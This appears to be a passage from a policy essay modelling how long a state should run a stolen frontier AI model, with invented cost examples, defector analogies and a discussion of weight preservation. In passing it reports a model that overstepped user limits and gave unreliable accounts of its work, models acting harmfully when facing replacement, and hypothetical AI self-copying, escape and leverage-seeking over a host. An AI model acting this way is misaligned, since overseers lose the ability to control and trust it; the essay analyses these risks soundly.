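The value of the lead is what the host gains from having a more capable system than the next-best one. The expected loss is the chance of harm in that month times the size of the harm. Both the running cost and the expected loss include only the excess over the next-best system's, since the host would also have to pay for a replacement, which could also go wrong. The expected loss therefore reflects the system's marginal danger rather than its absolute danger.

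If discarding the system costs nothing, the host should run it while n(t) is positive and stop when n(t) reaches zero. But discarding often does cost something, for example because the host has to rewrite software that relies on the system. Let D be this one-time cost, and let i be the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a cost weighs on the host if it comes a month later. A host that waits another month gets n(t) for that month and also puts off paying D, which is worth i × D. If D is 100 and i is 1 percent, the delay is worth 1. Waiting therefore pays as long as n(t) + i × D is above zero, and the host should stop when

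n(t) = −i × D

The host should accept a monthly loss as long as it is smaller than what the host saves by delaying the cost of discarding the system. This rule assumes that n(t) keeps falling. A host that expects retraining to produce a much better system next month may be right to accept a larger loss this month.

### An invented example

Suppose that each month, every ECI point of lead is worth 1 unit, running the system costs 1 unit, and the expected loss is 2 units (a 0.5 percent chance of losing 400). These values are invented. As before, the lead is 8 points and the next-best system improves by 14 points a year.

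At the start, n is 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. The lead shrinks by 14/12, or about 1.17 points a month, so n reaches zero after about 4.3 months. The harbored AI is still 3 points ahead at that point, but those 3 points only just pay for the running cost and the risk. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Case | Months until the host should stop |
|---|---|
| Frozen system | 4.3 |
| Host improves it by 7 points a year | 8.6 |
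| Same improvement, and expected loss rises by 0.25 a month | 6.0 |
| Host improves it by 14 points a year, with the same rising loss | 20 |
| Frozen system, discarding costs 100, discount rate 1% a month | 5.1 |
| Frozen system, host bears only a quarter of the loss | 5.6 |

The expected loss might rise because the host gives the system more access, or because retraining makes it more capable of doing damage. In the 20-month case, the lead never shrinks. The host stops because the expected loss has grown from 2 units to 7, which equals the benefit of an 8-point lead minus the running cost. The table also leaves out the cost of improving the system. If retraining used another unit's worth of chips each month, the 8.6 months would fall to 6.9.

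The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster, the number the host knows least about. If the chance is 1 percent a month instead of 0.5, the host should stop the frozen system after 2.6 months. If it is 1.75 percent, the host should never start it. Experience won't help the host much in telling these chances apart, because a system with a 0.5 percent monthly chance gets through four months without a disaster 98 percent of the time, and one with a 1.75 percent chance does so 93 percent of the time.

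Even if the host has the right number, it may not want to take the gamble. Over its 4.3 months, the frozen system produces about 19 units after running costs, and the expected loss is nearly 9. The host therefore accepts a 2 percent chance of losing 400 units for an expected net gain of about 11. A government that could not survive such a loss should consider more than the average outcome.

### How the cost of discarding traps a host

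In the table, a discard cost of 100 delays the host's decision to discard the system by less than a month, even though 100 is about nine times what the host gains from the system. The delay is short because once the system is in place, the host has to pay the 100 sooner or later, and waiting saves only the interest. The same cost should have kept the host from taking in the system at all. A host that thinks about discarding only when the time comes can therefore make a bad bargain, even if it then discards the system at a sensible time.

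If D, the cost of discarding the system, is above 300, the host never discards it, even after the lead is gone and the host no longer needs it. Keeping the system then costs 3 units a month, 1 for running it and 2 in expected losses, but delaying a cost of more than 300 saves more than 3 units a month.

The host may also lose more by discarding the system as more of its software and staff come to rely on it. Suppose this loss, D, starts at zero and rises by 2 units with each month of use. A host that foresees this should stop using the system after about 2.6 months instead of 4.3. If it ignores the growing loss, it will stop later and lose more from discarding the system.

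### When others bear the loss

If three quarters of the expected loss falls on other countries, the host keeps the frozen system for 5.6 months, over five weeks longer than if it bore the whole loss. During those extra weeks the host still gains, but less than other countries can expect to lose.

The effect is much larger for a more dangerous system. If the total expected loss is 7 units a month, a host that counted all the harm would not run the system at all. A host that bears a quarter of that loss counts only 1.75 units, starts with a net value of 5.25, and runs the system for four and a half months. Other countries can expect to lose almost 24 units in that time.

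The same thing can happen within a country. A ruling party may get most of the benefit from a system that reads its opponents' mail, while the public bears most of the damage if the system disrupts hospitals or the power grid.

### Three kinds of host

A leading AI power has the least to gain from a harbored system, because its own companies already offer something nearly as good or better. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists November scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. The index uses a different scale from the ECI, so these scores can't be put directly into the formula, but they show how close the leaders are.

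Even the ranking of the systems depends on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost. The comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. In the invented example, the host should run the system only if the lead is worth more than 3 units a month, a threshold that a leading power with a 2-point lead would never reach.

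A leading power might still want to look at a rival's model. Its engineers could study the weights for a few weeks on isolated computers, to find weaknesses or clues to the training methods, without putting the system to work. But it also has its own models to protect, and if it sheltered a rival's model, it could hardly object when other states sheltered one of its own.

A middle power with plenty of chips but no frontier developer has a reason to keep a stolen model, because it can run the model and has nothing as good of its own. But it can probably rent something as good. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which Mynavi News puts level with September's GPT-6 Astra on the index. At list prices, Sol cost $1.01 per task and GPT-6 Astra $6.24. A middle power that stole GPT-6 Astra in September could therefore have rented an equally good model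 by mid-November for about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's list price.

The host can't use a rented model for secret documents that may not leave the country, or for attacks that commercial models refuse to carry out. Suppose half of the lead's value comes from such work, and the host can rent a frontier model for the rest. Each point of lead is then worth half a unit, and the host should stop after 1.7 months.

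A middle power also has a lot to lose if someone finds out, because it depends on foreign companies for both chips and rented models. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the origin side discovers the system and responds by inflicting a loss of 40 units, the host's expected loss rises from 2 units to 4. The host should then stop after 2.6 months, even with the full value of the lead. If it can also rent a frontier model for half of the work, it should not take in the system.

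An isolated state may do better to give up a harbored AI within months, even though it can't rent American models and has less to fear from sanctions because it already lives under them. If it has the chips to run a stolen frontier model, it can also run a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3. It probably also has fewer experts who can check the system's work, so its expected loss may be higher, perhaps 3 units instead of 2. In that case it should stop using the system after 3.4 months, sooner than a middle power that has no fear of discovery.

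The harbored AI is worth keeping for much longer if the isolated state has no access to new open-weight models. If the state's next-best system improves by only 3 points a year, the harbored AI is worth keeping for 16 months. If the leaders also ignore three quarters of the loss, they will keep it for 25 months.

| Host | Initial lead | Next-best system's improvement per year | Expected monthly loss | Months worth keeping |
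|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 2 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle power, no fear of discovery | 8 | 14 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Middle power, risk of retaliation | 8 | 14 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Isolated state with new open-weight models | 8 | 14 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Isolated state without them | 8 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The running cost is 1 unit in every row, the system is frozen, and each point of lead is worth 1 unit. The exact months mean little, but the comparison suggests that access to alternatives matters more than how badly a state gets on with its neighbors. It also suggests that the supply of open-weight models, which many people regard as a danger, gives states a reason to give up stolen ones.

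### Sealing the system away

A host that no longer wants to run its system can keep it instead of deleting it. Developers face a similar choice about their own models and have tended to keep them.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the launch in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside services when that might be unsafe. Its accounts of what it had done were also less reliable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar.

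OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the improvement from one version to the next. A host would similarly compare its harbored AI with the next-best system. A modest gain in capability may not justify keeping a system that oversteps its instructions and then gives a misleading account of what it did.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Mynavi News notes that after GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Gemini 4 Carbon did so on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI had no better Astra on sale until it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, almost two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

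But OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, Digital Trends reports. If a host shelves a stolen system because it oversteps its instructions, the system will have the same fault when the host runs it again, unless the host has learned how to retrain it in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* pledges to preserve the weights of the company's released models and of every future model that it uses heavily itself. Anthropic made the pledge partly because some users prefer an older model, researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and some models had acted harmfully in tests when they faced replacement. The most speculative reason it gives is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

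Storing a model is far cheaper than keeping it available. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still talk to it and others can apply for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every later model.

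For a host, too, the cost of storage is trivial, so the decision depends on whether the sealed file is worth the risk of theft. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, raises this objection to Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights. He argues that if a model turned out to be dangerous enough, for instance because it could help build biological weapons, Anthropic should break its promise and destroy the weights, because a thief might take them, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out.

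His argument is stronger for a host, which already knows that thieves can steal this model because it probably got its own copy that way. If sealing the file cuts the monthly chance of losing 400 units from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.2 units a month. The host then gains by keeping the file only if the benefit is greater than that.

The host might have a reason to keep a system it no longer uses. If a program that the AI wrote turns out to contain a hidden weakness, the host will want the original system to find out whether it tends to leave others. The host may also want a spare in case developers stop releasing open-weight models. But a sealed model becomes outdated as fast as one in use, so within months it is worth less as a spare and, for most purposes, worth less to a thief.

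### Deleting it or handing it over

Deletion removes only the copies that the host can find, not the origin side's copy or any that the original thief sold to someone else. A system with access to outside networks might also have made unauthorized copies. A frontier model is too big to hide just anywhere, but a smaller model it had trained might not be. Anthropic mentions experiments suggesting that small AI models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens within months.

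The host can delete the system quietly and without anyone's consent, which is an advantage. But because the deletion is quiet, no other state can confirm it, so the host gets no reward for it.

The host might win concessions by handing the system over, such as access to chips or an end to sanctions. On the first day in the invented example, a host with a frozen system can expect a net gain of about 11 units from keeping it. After two months, only about 3 of those units are still to come, so the host would be better off trading the system for any concession worth more than that. After 4.3 months, it should be willing to give the system up for nothing. However, the origin side has the most reason to offer concessions at the beginning, while the stolen system can do things that few others can. A host that waits until it no longer wants the system may get nothing in return for it.

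A person can keep their exchange value much longer. Alexander Zaporozhsky was a KGB colonel whom the CIA had brought to the United States. According to The Washington Times (2021), Russian agents persuaded him in 2001 that he could safely visit Moscow for a reunion. The Russian authorities arrested him at the airport, and he was sentenced to 18 years for spying. In 2010 Russia exchanged him and three other Russians for ten of its own agents. By then he could hardly have told Moscow anything new, but the United States still wanted him back, and Russia could not return him without giving him up.

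A host can return one copy of the system's weights and keep another, so returning a copy wouldn't prove that it had stopped using the system. It could offer something harder to fake or more useful, such as an account of how the theft happened, the names of others who received the weights, or inspections of its data centers. A secretive state would lose far more by allowing inspections than by giving up the model.

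### Why the CIA supports defectors for life

The CIA keeps supporting defectors after it has nothing left to ask them, although by the logic of n(t) it should part with them at that point. Joseph Augustyn, the former head of its resettlement center, told The Cipher Brief that the agency is responsible for all the defectors in its program for life. They get a house, a stipend and usually new identities, and some get English lessons. Augustyn told The Washington Times that the number of open cases was in the high hundreds. The CIA does not expel defectors who break its rules, as the US Marshals' witness protection program can.

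Part of the reason is recruitment. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year for resettlement, and case officers sometimes promise a place in order to recruit an agent. The Kremlin official whom the CIA took out of Russia in 2017 had worked for the agency for about ten years while still in post, according to Augustyn. People take such risks more readily if the agency has a record of keeping its promises.

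The stopping rule can account for this, because D includes the loss of any future agents that abandoning one defector would cause. Suppose a retired defector costs 1 unit a month and produces nothing. With a discount rate of 1 percent a month, supporting that person indefinitely is worthwhile if D is at least 100. An agency that constantly recruits people could easily lose that much by breaking its word.

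Augustyn also calls the CIA "morally responsible" for the safety of its agents, so recruitment isn't the only motive. Both interviews rely on his account, and he ran the program; a CIA spokeswoman declined to comment. Some defectors, such as Victor Gundarev, complained of broken promises. But even grudging lifelong support is more than a service would give if it considered only what each defector could still tell it.

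A state has much less reason to build a reputation for treating AI systems well than for treating defectors well, since a stolen model doesn't choose its host. The reputation would matter only to an escaped agent looking for a government to take it in. Future models might read about how hosts treated earlier ones, if those accounts reached their training data. But a state would need to expect more than one such agent before it put much effort into its reputation.

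The recruitment motive does apply to people who help with the theft. An engineer who brings a developer's model weights to a foreign government is an ordinary defector, and others considering the same move will want to know whether the government kept its promises to that engineer. The host could reasonably support the engineer for life and delete the model within the year.

Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights is closer to the CIA's policy, because a developer will have to deal with many more models. A house and an income plainly help a retired spy, but it is less clear that keeping a model's weights helps the model. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the pledge, describes it as a good precedent but a doubtful benefit to the models.

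### Retaliation by rivals

Origin states have often taken revenge on defectors. The Washington Times mentions the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in Britain, which Moscow's agents are accused of carrying out, and the 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal there. Russian agents nearly found Aleksandr Poteyev, who had helped expose a network of ten Russian spies, after he bought a fishing license in Florida under his real name.

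Harming one copy of an AI system achieves little if the host has others. A rival that wanted revenge would have to target the host itself, for instance by cutting off its chip supply, ending its access to rented models or attacking its data centers. The rival could also shelter a system stolen from the host, if the host had a developer whose systems were worth stealing.

Retaliation gives the host a reason to discard the system earlier only if doing so would end the retaliation. If trade restrictions cost the host 2 units a month and would stop as soon as it discarded the system, the host should discard the frozen system after 2.6 months instead of 4.3. But the rival has to believe that the system is gone. If the rival would keep the restrictions in place regardless, they don't change n(t), and the host might as well keep the system for the full 4.3 months.

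If a rival threatens to punish a state for having harbored its system at all, the state has good reason never to take the system in, provided it thinks the rival will find out. Once the state has the system, though, the same threat discourages it from admitting it. The host can delete the system secretly without penalty, whereas handing it over means confessing. A rival that wants to know who has its model and what the model has done would do better to promise that a host which comes forward early will escape the worst penalties.

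### Who gains bargaining power?

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how bargains between governments and foreign companies change over time. A government that wants a copper mine has to offer attractive terms, because the company can invest elsewhere. Once the company has paid for the shafts and the smelter, it can't take them away, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon, an economist, called this the *obsolescing bargain*. Companies are in a better position if they keep bringing in new technology that the government can't get without them.

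A system used as a tool has no terms to negotiate, but an agent with its own aims faces an extreme form of the mining company's problem. The agent may be able to ask for a good deal before the host has the weights, but afterwards the host holds the file and the agent's lead shrinks every month. Only an agent that kept improving could expect to stay in demand.

However, the host also invests money in the arrangement. It may write software around the system, retrain it, and let its own staff go. If those investments work only with this system, the host can no longer easily leave.

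In the invented example, the 8-point lead lasts seven months and is worth about 27 units, which the host would lose if the system stopped cooperating on the first day. After four months, the remaining lead is worth only about 5 units. But if the host would also have to spend 20 units on new software by then, it stands to lose 25, almost as much as at the start. After seven months the lead is gone, but the host would still lose 20 if the system refused to work. A system that understood this would have reason to encourage the host to build as much as possible around it.

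The host can protect itself by writing software that works with other models and by giving an open-weight model a share of the same tasks from the beginning. This uses some money and chips in the months when the harbored AI is most valuable, but it keeps D low and makes it much easier to compare the harbored AI with the next-best system.

Even if the system has no aims, the officials who run it may want to keep it because their budget and standing may depend on it. They will probably also write the assessments of how safe it is and how far ahead it is. If they exaggerate its lead by 3 points, the government will keep the frozen system until about seven months have passed, when it is no better than a model anyone can download. Another department could run the comparison instead, preferably one that would not lose staff if the system were discarded.
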